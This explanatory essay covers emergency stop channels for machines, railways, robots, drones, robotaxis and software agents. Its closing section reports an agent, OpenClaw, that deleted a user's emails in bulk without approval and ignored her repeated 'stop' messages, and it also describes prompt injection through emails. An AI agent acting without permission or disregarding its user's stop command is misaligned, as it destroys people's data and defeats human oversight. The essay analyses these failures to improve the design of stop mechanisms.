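The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that disable the other channel as well. The remaining failures, 1 − β, are independent. The chance that a stop fails is then approximately

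((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 5 percent, the first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.00022. The total is 0.00024, or about one emergency in 4,100. Shared failures are a small minority of failures, but they cause 90 percent of the cases in which nobody can stop the machine.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both channels fail on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
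| 0% | 0.000026 | 171 times |
| 1% | 0.000069 | 64 times |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 10 times |
| 20% | 0.00089 | 5 times |

A third channel would hardly help. If the shared failures disable all three, the chance that every channel fails drops only from 0.00024 to 0.00022 at a β of 5 percent. Reducing β to 1 percent, for example by using different cable routes and different software, lowers that chance far more.

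β is hard to determine because shared failures are too rare on any one machine to be counted. Designers therefore usually estimate β or score the precautions they have taken, as Wen and Tan did for their emergency stop prototype. A calculated figure of 0.00024 is only as accurate as that judgement.

The formula also assumes that emergencies are independent of the state of the channels, which was not true in any of the three incidents. The explosions that made the disconnect necessary also cut its cables, and the mistakes that brought down Rogers' core and Facebook's backbone also locked the engineers out. If one emergency in 20 disables both channels as it begins, the stop fails in at least 5 percent of emergencies, about 200 times the calculated figure. More frequent proof tests cannot reduce this part of the risk, because both channels may work perfectly until the emergency starts.

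### What proof tests can and cannot find

Frequent testing is a cheap alternative to more equipment for faults that develop unnoticed. A single channel tested monthly has a 0.00037 chance of failure, not much worse than two channels tested yearly with a β of 5 percent. If it were tested every 20 days, the single channel would be as reliable as the two together.

Staggering the tests also helps. If technicians test one channel in January and the other in July, a fault common to both stays hidden for at most six months. This lowers the chance of failure from 0.00024 to about 0.00012 without additional tests, provided that anyone who finds a fault in one channel immediately checks the other.

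These figures assume that a test finds every fault. If it misses one fault in ten, and those faults stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years, the single channel's average chance of failure rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083. The missed faults account for more than half of that total.

*Deepwater Horizon* had a gap of this kind. Its crew regularly closed and reopened the blind shear ram, but these tests did not use the high-pressure emergency circuit that contained the miswired valve. Engineering Services also found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman's critical parts before the blowout preventer went down to the Macondo well. According to the Chemical Safety Board, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required a test of the deadman at the time, and both pods would have failed the manufacturer's factory tests because of their wiring faults.

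Even a full test could have missed faults. The deadman had four subsystems, two in each pod, and the control system could not test them one at a time, so a test could succeed with three of the four broken. If each subsystem had a 10 percent chance of being broken, independently of the others, the combined test would pass 99.99 percent of the time, but at least one subsystem would be broken in about a third of those passes. To find such faults, a technician has to test each subsystem with the other three disconnected.

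Testing each channel separately does not show that the channels are independent. An engineer who logged in to Rogers' management network the day before the outage would presumably have found nothing wrong, because the core was running. To find a shared dependency, testers have to switch off the data path first and then try to stop the machine.

Few organisations rehearse large-scale network failures by switching off a live network, since doing so is itself risky. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre or a whole region, which helped it restart its services safely, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Rogers's drills before 2022 did not reveal the missing backup connections. It later ran tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure, and Xona Partners recommended going further. A cautious operator can begin with one site during planned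 maintenance and keep someone beside the equipment in case the stop channel fails.

### A checklist of hidden dependencies

Diagrams of a stop channel usually show its cables and devices but often leave out the services that those parts rely on. Designers can find these services by tracing everything the channel needs, starting with what the operator needs to reach the trigger.

Some shared dependencies belong to other companies. A backup line from a second provider may run through the same duct as the main line, or the second provider may rent capacity from the first. Rogers' outage also affected other internet providers that used its network, so a Rogers customer with a backup connection from one of them could have lost both.

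Clocks are easy to overlook because they rarely cause trouble in normal use. Many secure logins rely on digital certificates that are valid only between certain dates. After a power cut, a small controller with no clock battery may start up with a date years in the past and reject every certificate. It can correct the date by contacting a time server, unless that server is on the network that has failed.

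| Dependency | How it can disable the stop channel | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One failure cuts supply to both channels, or a backup battery is flat. | Switch off the main supply and try the stop. Test the batteries under load. |
| Login | The login server or door-badge system is on the failed network. | Keep a protected way to log in and enter the building that works without the network. |
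| Name lookup | Operators know the name of the stop equipment but not its numerical address. | Store the addresses offline and try the stop with DNS switched off. |
| Clocks | A wrong date or time causes a valid login or command to fail. | Restart the equipment without access to a time server. |
| Shared fibre | Both lines use the same duct, building or underlying provider. | Ask each provider for the physical route, and ask again after any change. |
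| Shared software | The same bug, update or wrong setting affects both channels. | Use different software where practical, and never update both channels at once. |
| Operators' own phones | Staff cannot call one another because their phones use the failed network. | Give key staff a second SIM card or a radio, and agree on a meeting place. |

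## Can the stop channel itself be attacked?

A stop channel can be attacked even if it has its own power, cables and login. An attacker may forge a stop command to halt a machine that is working normally, or disable the channel so that a genuine command has no effect. The usual protection against forgery is checking who sent the command, but any such check can also fail and block an authorised person who needs to stop the machine.

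### What a check on the sender costs

The stop button on a factory machine has no lock, because anyone who sees a hand caught in the machine should be able to press it. Misuse is a small problem, since someone misusing the button has to stand beside the machine and can stop only that one. A radio or network command can come from someone out of sight and may reach many machines, so designers have more reason to require proof of identity. But that requirement can also block a legitimate stop, because operators forget passwords and digital keys expire. During Facebook's 2021 outage, the company's own security measures slowed the engineers who were trying to repair its network.

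A rough calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Suppose a system has n genuine emergencies a year, and the check blocks a fraction q of the stop commands sent in them. It also prevents m false stops a year. The check does more good than harm if a blocked stop is less than

m/(nq)

times as harmful as a false stop. With 10 emergencies and 100 false stops a year, a check that blocks 1 percent of genuine commands is worthwhile only if a blocked stop is less than 1,000 times as harmful as a false one. That would be hard to justify on a machine that can kill. If the check blocks only one genuine command in 10,000, the ratio rises to 100,000. The number of false stops is the hardest figure to estimate, because it can jump as soon as people learn how easy the channel is to misuse.

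### Poland's radio stop

Polish trains have a radio stop, an emergency signal that makes every train within range brake. The signal had no encryption or authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*. In late August 2023, false signals near the city of Szczecin stopped at least 20 trains and disrupted traffic for hours. More false signals followed over the next two days. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) puts the total at nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed, in at least four regions.

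Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, over three false signals sent that Sunday morning. *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (Notes from Poland, 2023) reports that one of the men was a police officer. A government security official linked the disruption to Russian efforts to destabilise the country, while a cybersecurity website said it was probably a prank. The signals did not identify their sender, so they could not be used to determine which explanation was right.

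Unauthorised stop signals had disrupted Polish trains before that weekend. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* describes a state audit that covered such disruption between 2020 and 2023. The arrests did not end the problem. False stops began in Lower Silesia in March 2024, and it took several government agencies working together to catch a man in the act, according to *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a statement from ABW, Poland's internal security agency.

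Poland is replacing the old radio with GSM-R, a digital system that railways use across Europe. In a letter to an industry group, the network's operator, PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (2024), blamed the long delay on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a contractor that had not tried hard enough. The first lines switched over in December 2025. In *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), the operator said that the new system greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms and announced its extension to about 1,500 kilometres of line. That is less than 10 percent of the network, and TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* gives 2030 as the forecast completion date.

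The digital system is harder to misuse, but unlike the old radio stop, it depends on central equipment. Late on 23 June 2026, a GSM-R failure halted every train in Germany. finanzen.at's *WDH* (2026) reports that the planned replacement of a network switch triggered a software error. The system did not report the error, so it never changed over to its working backup. Staff could have made the change by hand, but they first had to rule out a cyberattack. There had been no attack, but checking for one prolonged the outage, which lasted about two hours.

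### The American end-of-train link

Many American trains carry a radio device on the last car that reports to the locomotive and can apply the brakes from the rear on command. This helps if a blockage in the train's air pipe cuts off the last cars from the driver's brake. On 10 July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of a flaw in this radio link in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-1727, affects every version of the protocol and is rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity on one common scale and 7.2 on a newer one.

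The device checks an incoming command only with a checksum, which detects accidental damage. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a false command. CISA warns that an attacker could use this flaw to bring a train to a sudden stop or cause its brakes to fail. When the agency last updated its warning, in September 2025, it knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

Railway engineers had known about the weakness for much longer. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* recounts that someone reported it to the Association of American Railroads in 2005, that Neil Smith found it independently in 2012, and that Eric Reuter presented it at a hackers' conference in 2018. Smith says the association wanted real-world proof rather than laboratory proof, but a real-world test would have been dangerous. In 2016 the association's head of security argued that no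 cyberattack had derailed a train outside a test, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. That was weak evidence of safety, because perhaps nobody had tried.

Smith believes an attacker with less than $500 of equipment could shut down the entire national railway. Chris Butera of CISA told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that an attacker would need access to the tracks, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol. Butera has the stronger case on a national shutdown, since one transmitter reaches only the trains within its range. But the Polish incidents showed that false stops in a few places can disrupt a lot of traffic.

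A software update cannot easily solve the problem, because both ends of the link have to change together. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, said no software fix was planned. In spring 2025 the association chose a new protocol instead. Ondas (2025), a company that helped develop the protocol and hopes to sell the equipment, estimated that railways would have to upgrade more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 end-of-train devices, starting in 2026. Smith did not expect the new systems before 2027, and thought a full replacement could take more than five years and cost over $7 billion. That is about $100,000 per device, which seems high for a radio, so the total is very uncertain. During the changeover, any new device that still accepts commands in the old format will have the same weakness.

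### Malware in the safety controller

A disabled stop channel may go unnoticed until someone needs it, whereas operators notice a false stop at once. In 2017 attackers gained control of the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, shut the plant down when a dangerous condition arises. In many plants the operators' shutdown buttons also feed into such controllers.

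The attackers moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). They installed malware there called Triton, which altered the controllers' software and gave the attackers complete remote control. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute and warns that people could have died if the plant had become unsafe while its controllers were unable to shut it down.

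Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The shutdown lasted several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022). The controllers' fail-safe design worked, but better-written malware might have stayed hidden. A yearly proof test might not have found it either, because an attacker with full control can let the shutdown function work during the test and disable it later. Adding a second controller of the same model would have helped little, since the same malware could infect both.

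The safety controllers were separate from the devices that ran the plant, but a network path connected them. The FBI therefore recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting the computers that program them to any other network. It also recommends locking the controllers in cabinets and keeping track of their keys. A key on the front of the controller sets whether it accepts new programming, and the operators' screens should show an alarm whenever the key is in the "program" position. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a new version in June 2018, but older versions were still in use nearly four years later.

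### A flaw in the management controller

Server operators face a similar risk from baseboard management controllers, the small computers that can switch a server off when its main processor has hung. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC software, which runs these controllers in servers from many manufacturers. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable controller over the network could bypass its login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

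On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers have exploited and gave US federal civilian agencies until 16 July to fix it. An intruder who controls these controllers can switch off many servers at once, or change the controllers so that the owner can no longer use them. A separate management network reduces the risk only if intruders cannot get into it. An intruder who does get in may be able to reach every controller, so operators should let only a few well-protected computers connect to the controllers.

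### Authentication without a server

A machine can check a stop command without contacting a login server. The operator's transmitter and the machine both store the same secret key, a long random number. The transmitter calculates an authentication code from the command, a counter and the key, then sends the command, the counter and the code. The machine repeats the calculation and acts on the command only if the codes match. It also rejects any counter value it has already accepted, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded command. Unlike a timestamp, a counter doesn't depend on accurate clocks, but both devices must keep its value when they lose power.

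The code has to be long enough that nobody can guess it. An attacker who tries 1,000 codes a second would find a 32-bit code in about 25 days on average, but a 64-bit code would take almost 300 million years. Sending 64 extra bits takes 6.4 milliseconds on a slow radio link of 10 kilobits per second, a small delay for most machines.

Managing the keys is harder. If all 70,000 American train devices shared one key, a thief who extracted it from a single device could forge commands to the rest. Each locomotive could set up a new key with its end-of-train device when the crew assembles the train. That would not work for the Polish radio stop, because a driver may need to stop an approaching train with which they have had no contact. Digital signatures would suit it better. Each radio would sign its commands with its own private key, and trains would carry a list of the matching public keys.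 A thief who stole a radio would get only that radio's private key, and the railway could remove the matching public key from the list. A typical 64-byte signature takes 51 milliseconds to send over the same slow link.

Designers also have to decide what a machine should do with a stop command that fails the check. If the machine stops anyway, the check achieves nothing, but if it ignores the command, an operator with a faulty key can't stop it. A test message at the start of each shift would reveal most faulty keys before an emergency.

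Releasing a stop should require a stricter check than triggering one, because a false release can start a machine with someone inside it, while a false stop usually wastes time. The delay while an operator proves their identity also does much less harm when the machine is already stopped.

### Letting telemetry out and nothing in

People far from a plant often need to see its measurements, but a network connection that sends them out could also let an attacker in. A one-way link, also called a unidirectional gateway or data diode, physically prevents this. One common design is an optical fibre with only a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other. Unlike a firewall, this link can't be misconfigured to let traffic in, because the detector can't transmit. The FBI recommends one-way links for any application that needs data from a safety system. These links also block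 floods of incoming traffic like the one at Browns Ferry.

The receiver on a one-way link cannot send acknowledgements, so the sender has no confirmation that a measurement arrived. It can send each measurement several times to reduce the chance of losing it. Checks that require a reply, such as PROFIsafe's round-trip time limit or Spot's challenge, do not work over such a link.

An outbound-only link also blocks incoming stop commands, so a remote operator needs a separate way to stop the plant, ideally one that can carry nothing else. A pair of wires with a relay contact can carry only "run" or "stop" to the safety controller. An attacker who took over those wires could cause a false stop or block a real one, but could not use them to install malware. The plant would still need protection against infected laptops and memory sticks, which bypass the link.

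### Buttons, second approvals and restart limits

A local button needs no key or password, and an attacker who wanted to stop 100 machines this way would have to visit each one. To protect against malware, the button must cut the power directly or through a simple relay. A button that only sends a request to a programmable controller is useless if an attacker has taken over the controller.

Some shutdowns are so large that a single stolen password should not be enough to start them. An organisation can require approval from two people, but this can block a legitimate shutdown if one of them is asleep. Suppose each person is available 90 percent of the time, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker has stolen that person's credentials.

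| Who must approve | Chance that too few people are available | Chance that an attacker has enough credentials |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of five people is better on both counts than relying on one person. The figures hold only if the five are independent, which they are not if they all depend on the same phone network and it fails, or if an attacker breaks into the server that stores all their credentials. Finding a second person takes time, so a shutdown that needs two people is not an emergency stop, and each machine or section should keep its own single-person stop.

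Limits on how often a command works should apply only to restarts. If a machine accepted only three stop commands an hour, an attacker could use up all three and leave the operator with none. Locking an account after several wrong passwords creates the same danger if operators need that account to stop the machine. A limit on restarts protects motors and people from rapid stopping and starting, but it makes each false stop last longer. With a minimum of ten minutes between a stop and a restart, six false stops an hour would keep the machine idle continuously.

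### Jamming

Authentication does not protect a radio channel against jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signal with noise. Jamming can block a stop command, but it triggers a stop if the machine is designed to halt when it no longer receives a regular "heartbeat" signal.

| Attack | Machine that stops on a signal | Machine that stops on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The stop command does not arrive, and the machine keeps running | False stop |
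| Forged "stop" message | False stop | False stop |
| Forged "run" message | No effect | The machine may keep running after the operator presses stop |

A machine that stops when it loses its heartbeat signal is safer against jamming, but it depends more on authentication. If an attacker can forge the heartbeat, the machine may never stop. A machine that waits for a stop signal needs authentication mainly to prevent false stops.

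An attacker can keep a heartbeat-controlled machine idle by jamming its radio link. This puts pressure on its owner to lengthen the time limit or turn the heartbeat off. A better response is to add a second radio in a different frequency band, so that the attacker has to jam both. The machine would run while either heartbeat arrived, but a stop command on either radio would still have to stop it at once.

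Jamming is most dangerous for a machine that cannot safely stop whenever it loses the signal, such as a rocket whose termination system waits for a command. A powerful ground transmitter makes the command harder to jam, and a receiver that continuously monitors the signal can warn the crew of interference before launch. An autonomous termination unit needs no radio command, but jamming of satellite navigation could affect it unless it also has inertial sensors.

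## Is stopping always safe?

An emergency stop can hurt someone even when it arrives in time, because the machine may fall, drop its load or block a road. Designers therefore have to choose the safe state before they decide how to reach it. They need to know what holds the machine up, how long that support will last without power, and who else needs the space where the machine comes to rest.

### An arm that can lose power

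A factory robot arm bolted to the floor is the easiest case. Springs clamp the brakes on its joints when the power goes off, so the arm can hold its position for as long as necessary. *IEEE Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development* (2025) calls this a very conventional safe state for fixed arms. However, an electromagnetic gripper drops its load when the power goes off, unlike one that springs hold shut.

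Mobile robots are harder to make safe, and manufacturers disagree about what their stop buttons should do. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a robot that keeps torque on its motors after a stop so that it does not slide down a slope. Because the motors remain under power, as in a category 2 stop, a fault could still move the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* describe a legged robot whose stop cuts power to every motor. The robot then cannot drive itself into anyone, but its legs do not lock, and the manual warns that it can slide on slopes, stairs or slippery floors.

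### A humanoid that falls

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, which takes power, sensors and working software. Locking the joints does not help much, because the robot may be off balance when they lock. If a rigid 1.7-metre rod topples from upright, its tip hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A limp robot would crumple instead, but according to the IEEE report, a machine of 60 kilograms or more could trap a child or an elderly person underneath. Machine Design's vendor-written *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

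In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics explains that its humanoid, Digit, originally had a safety controller outside the robot and fell if communication with that controller failed. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also operates when the robot loses communication. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

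A controlled stop of this kind works only if the robot can still balance. If the balancing software has failed, somebody has to choose between a powered robot that is behaving unpredictably and one that falls. A timer that cuts the power after a few seconds limits the unpredictable behavior but may make the robot fall. Agility has kept every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers, which protect people in both cases, but it intends its next model to work without them.

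Tests cannot yet establish how reliable such stops are. In the Siemens trial described earlier, a humanoid came to a balanced standstill in all 12 attempts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. According to the IEEE report, the usual measure, dangerous failures per hour, is also a poor fit because a robot with no broken parts can still fall, for example if someone bumps it or the floor is uneven. To regain its balance, it may have to step or swing an arm, and it could hit someone. Many safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards.

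In June 2026 ISO listed a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to humanoids in homes. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, expects publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

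### A drone that loses its link

A drone with rotors stays in the air only while its motors run. If they stopped at a height of 100 metres, the drone would fall for about 4.5 seconds and could hit the ground at nearly 160 km/h, ignoring air resistance. On a test range, where nobody is underneath, stopping the motors can still be the right choice. Elsewhere, a drone that loses contact with its pilot needs to land, return or keep flying.

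| Response to a lost link | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | The ground below is clear | Landing on a road, a crowd or water |
| Return to the start | The way back is clear and the battery will last | Hitting an obstacle or running out of power |
| Continue the planned route | The gap in coverage is short | Nobody can intervene if something else fails |

The best response can change during a flight. A drone 3 kilometres from its starting point needs 5 minutes to get back at 10 metres per second, but a headwind of 5 metres per second doubles that to 10. With 7 minutes of battery left, it would get home in still air but run out of power on the way back in that wind. The flight software has to keep recalculating whether a return is possible, and choose a closer landing place if it isn't. Returning also requires a position fix, which jamming may have blocked along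 with the link. If one jammer cuts off 20 drones, all of them may head for the same landing pad, so they need different heights or arrival times.

Current rules leave much of this choice to manufacturers and operators. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires drones in classes C1 to C3, which weigh up to 25 kilograms, to have a reliable and predictable method for recovering a lost link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others in the air and on the ground.

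Part 107, the US rule for small drones, does not prescribe a particular response to loss of control. It requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight and ensure that it poses no undue hazard if control fails for any reason. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, flights beyond the pilot's sight need individual waivers, but a proposed rule, Part 108, would remove that requirement for qualified operators. The Federal Aviation Administration sent a draft of the rule for government review in July 2026. The draft was still under review on 3 December, four days before the rule's deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

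### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Passengers in a stopped car are often safe, but the car may block people who urgently need the road. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

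Waymo noticed no serious problem in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose sharply, the remote workers fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for a reply. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Some accounts of the day reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could stop several times, and the total includes stops in ordinary congestion. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

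Those records appear in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. A dispatcher called about that car at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

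Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At 5:46 the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The hotline was part of the city's stop channel, since dispatchers used it to get cars moved. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had delayed answers on the hotline as well as responses to the cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

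Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. The city received the most reports of blocked roads between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Empty cars still had to find a place to park or drive back to a depot, often through more dark intersections. At 8:24 p.m. the co-chief executive told Lurie that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear.

### Waymo's explanation and its critics

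Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It also told the March hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for urgent problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to answer faster.

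Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. He added that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

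The timeline partly supports this criticism. Waymo says it suspended service less than an hour after requests surged, which is not especially slow. But the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 p.m., had already found a Waymo in the way. An earlier suspension would have let cars leave while remote workers still had time to help them.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He said the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to cross without a human check. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but Waymo has not said how many of them involved a check. It also has not said how often the remote workers told a car not to go, which would show how useful the checks were.

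Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* focuses on where the cars stopped. Engineers call the state a self-driving car ends up in after a problem its "minimal risk condition". Smith, a legal scholar, has long argued that this term needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is not in a safe condition.

State regulators do not appear to have published any findings about the outage by early December 2026. Soon after the outage, the commission said it was "looking into specifics", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and in January a commission judge sent Waymo a list of questions. Waymo answered that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. Since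 1 July 2026, a state law passed before the outage has required that first responders who call a robotaxi company reach a human within 30 seconds.

### How many operators a fleet needs

Remote workers form a queue much like the one in a network switch, with cars in place of frames. The number needed to keep up is

staff = vehicles × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. If 800 cars each make one one-minute request an hour, the formula gives about 13 people. At ten requests an hour, it gives 133. These are averages and include no spare capacity. If requests arrive at random, about one in six would have to wait on a normal day even with 18 people.

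When there are too few operators, the queue eventually levels off, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Suppose each car drives for six minutes between requests and each answer still takes a minute. With 70 operators, the fleet gets 70 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one every 11.4 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for the other 5.4. At any moment, about 380 cars are stopped in the road.

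| Operators | Time a car stands still per request | Cars standing still, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 133 | 1 minute | 114 |
| 70 | 5.4 minutes | 380 |
| 33 | 18 minutes | 600 |
| 13 | 56 minutes | 720 |

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If the 2,200 cars outside San Francisco each made a one-minute request every hour, they would occupy 37 operators and leave 33 for the city. If 70 is the total staff rather than the number on each shift, fewer would be available.

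A company can't find ten times as many trained operators within minutes, so it has to reduce the number of requests. If marking a blackout region removed nine requests in ten, the 800 cars would again need about 13 people.

### Stops that leave the road clear

A car needs several kinds of stop. Pulling over to the kerb or into a side street is usually best, while stopping in the lane should be a last resort for a car that cannot safely move. Hard braking is for when a collision is imminent. The wrong kind can create a new danger, since a car that brakes hard in fast traffic may be hit from behind.

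The car also needs a fallback that requires no human. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down wireless communications, no remote worker could have helped. On a factory machine, a time-out that stops the motors is usually safe, but it doesn't help a car that has already stopped at an intersection. If no answer comes within, say, 30 seconds, the car should cross when its sensors show a clear gap, or else turn off and park. Crossing without approval could cause a crash, so a company has to compare that risk with the harm of blocking the road. Both depend on the situation, since waiting on an empty street is harmless but can be deadly if an ambulance is stuck behind the car.

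A fleet-wide command should not wait behind individual requests. If 33 operators had to instruct 829 cars one at a time, at a minute each, they would need about 25 minutes. A single message to every car in the area could take seconds if it had its own priority and did not need a free operator. The command should direct cars to clear the road and park, because "stop" would leave all 829 wherever they were. It should also stagger their return. Videos from that evening showed Waymos jammed outside one of the company's depots, and Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have to move particular cars first.

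First responders need a way to move a car without relying on the company's phone line. Firefighters now try hand signals first, then speak to a company representative through the car's external speaker. If the representative cannot move the car remotely, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. A release that firefighters could operate at the car would have saved the dispatchers their time on hold, but its theft protection would have to keep working in a blackout.

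## How can a software agent be stopped from outside its own conversation?

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account. People usually direct an agent by typing messages to it, and in an emergency many would type "stop". That message is an in-band command because it reaches the model through the same input as everything else the agent reads. Other stops bypass the conversation and act on the program itself, its credentials (passwords and digital keys), its network connection, its link to the model, or its queue of waiting tasks.

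### One input for instructions and data

An agent works in a loop. A program combines the agent's standing instructions, the user's messages and whatever the agent has read so far, such as emails or web pages, into one text. It sends this text to a model, which replies with the next action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything again.

A typed "stop" becomes part of that text, and the model sees it only when the program next sends the text. If the agent is running a ten-minute command, the message may go unread until the command finishes. Even after reading it, the model may carry on, because nothing in the loop forces it to stop.

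Instructions can also get lost as the conversation grows. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 400 emails of 500 tokens each will fill it. Many agent programs make room by replacing older text with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may leave out an instruction from the start of the conversation.

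Bruce Schneier's 2024 essay on Schneier on Security argues that language models have the same flaw as the old telephone exchanges that people could control with a whistle. An attacker can put a command in an email, and a model that reads the email may carry it out. AT&T could move its control messages to a separate channel. That is much harder with a language model, which is useful largely because what it reads changes what it does. Schneier expected researchers to solve this someday and suggested using narrower systems in the meantime, such as one that can only read licence plates for a traffic camera.

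The essay is about false commands, but the same problem affects genuine ones. If a model cannot reliably tell its user's words from those in an email, there is no guarantee that it will obey the user's "stop".

### OpenClaw and the inbox

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, ran into this problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent program running on her Mac mini at home. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot.

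At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She later wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini and, according to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, ended the agent there.

Yue said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". Compaction explains why the agent started without her approval, but not why it ignored three later messages. The screenshot does not show whether those messages waited in a queue until the agent finished or the model read them and continued.

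It is also unclear how much email she lost. A speaker quoted by Ahmed said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot was to trash everything older than 15 February except the emails on a list to keep.

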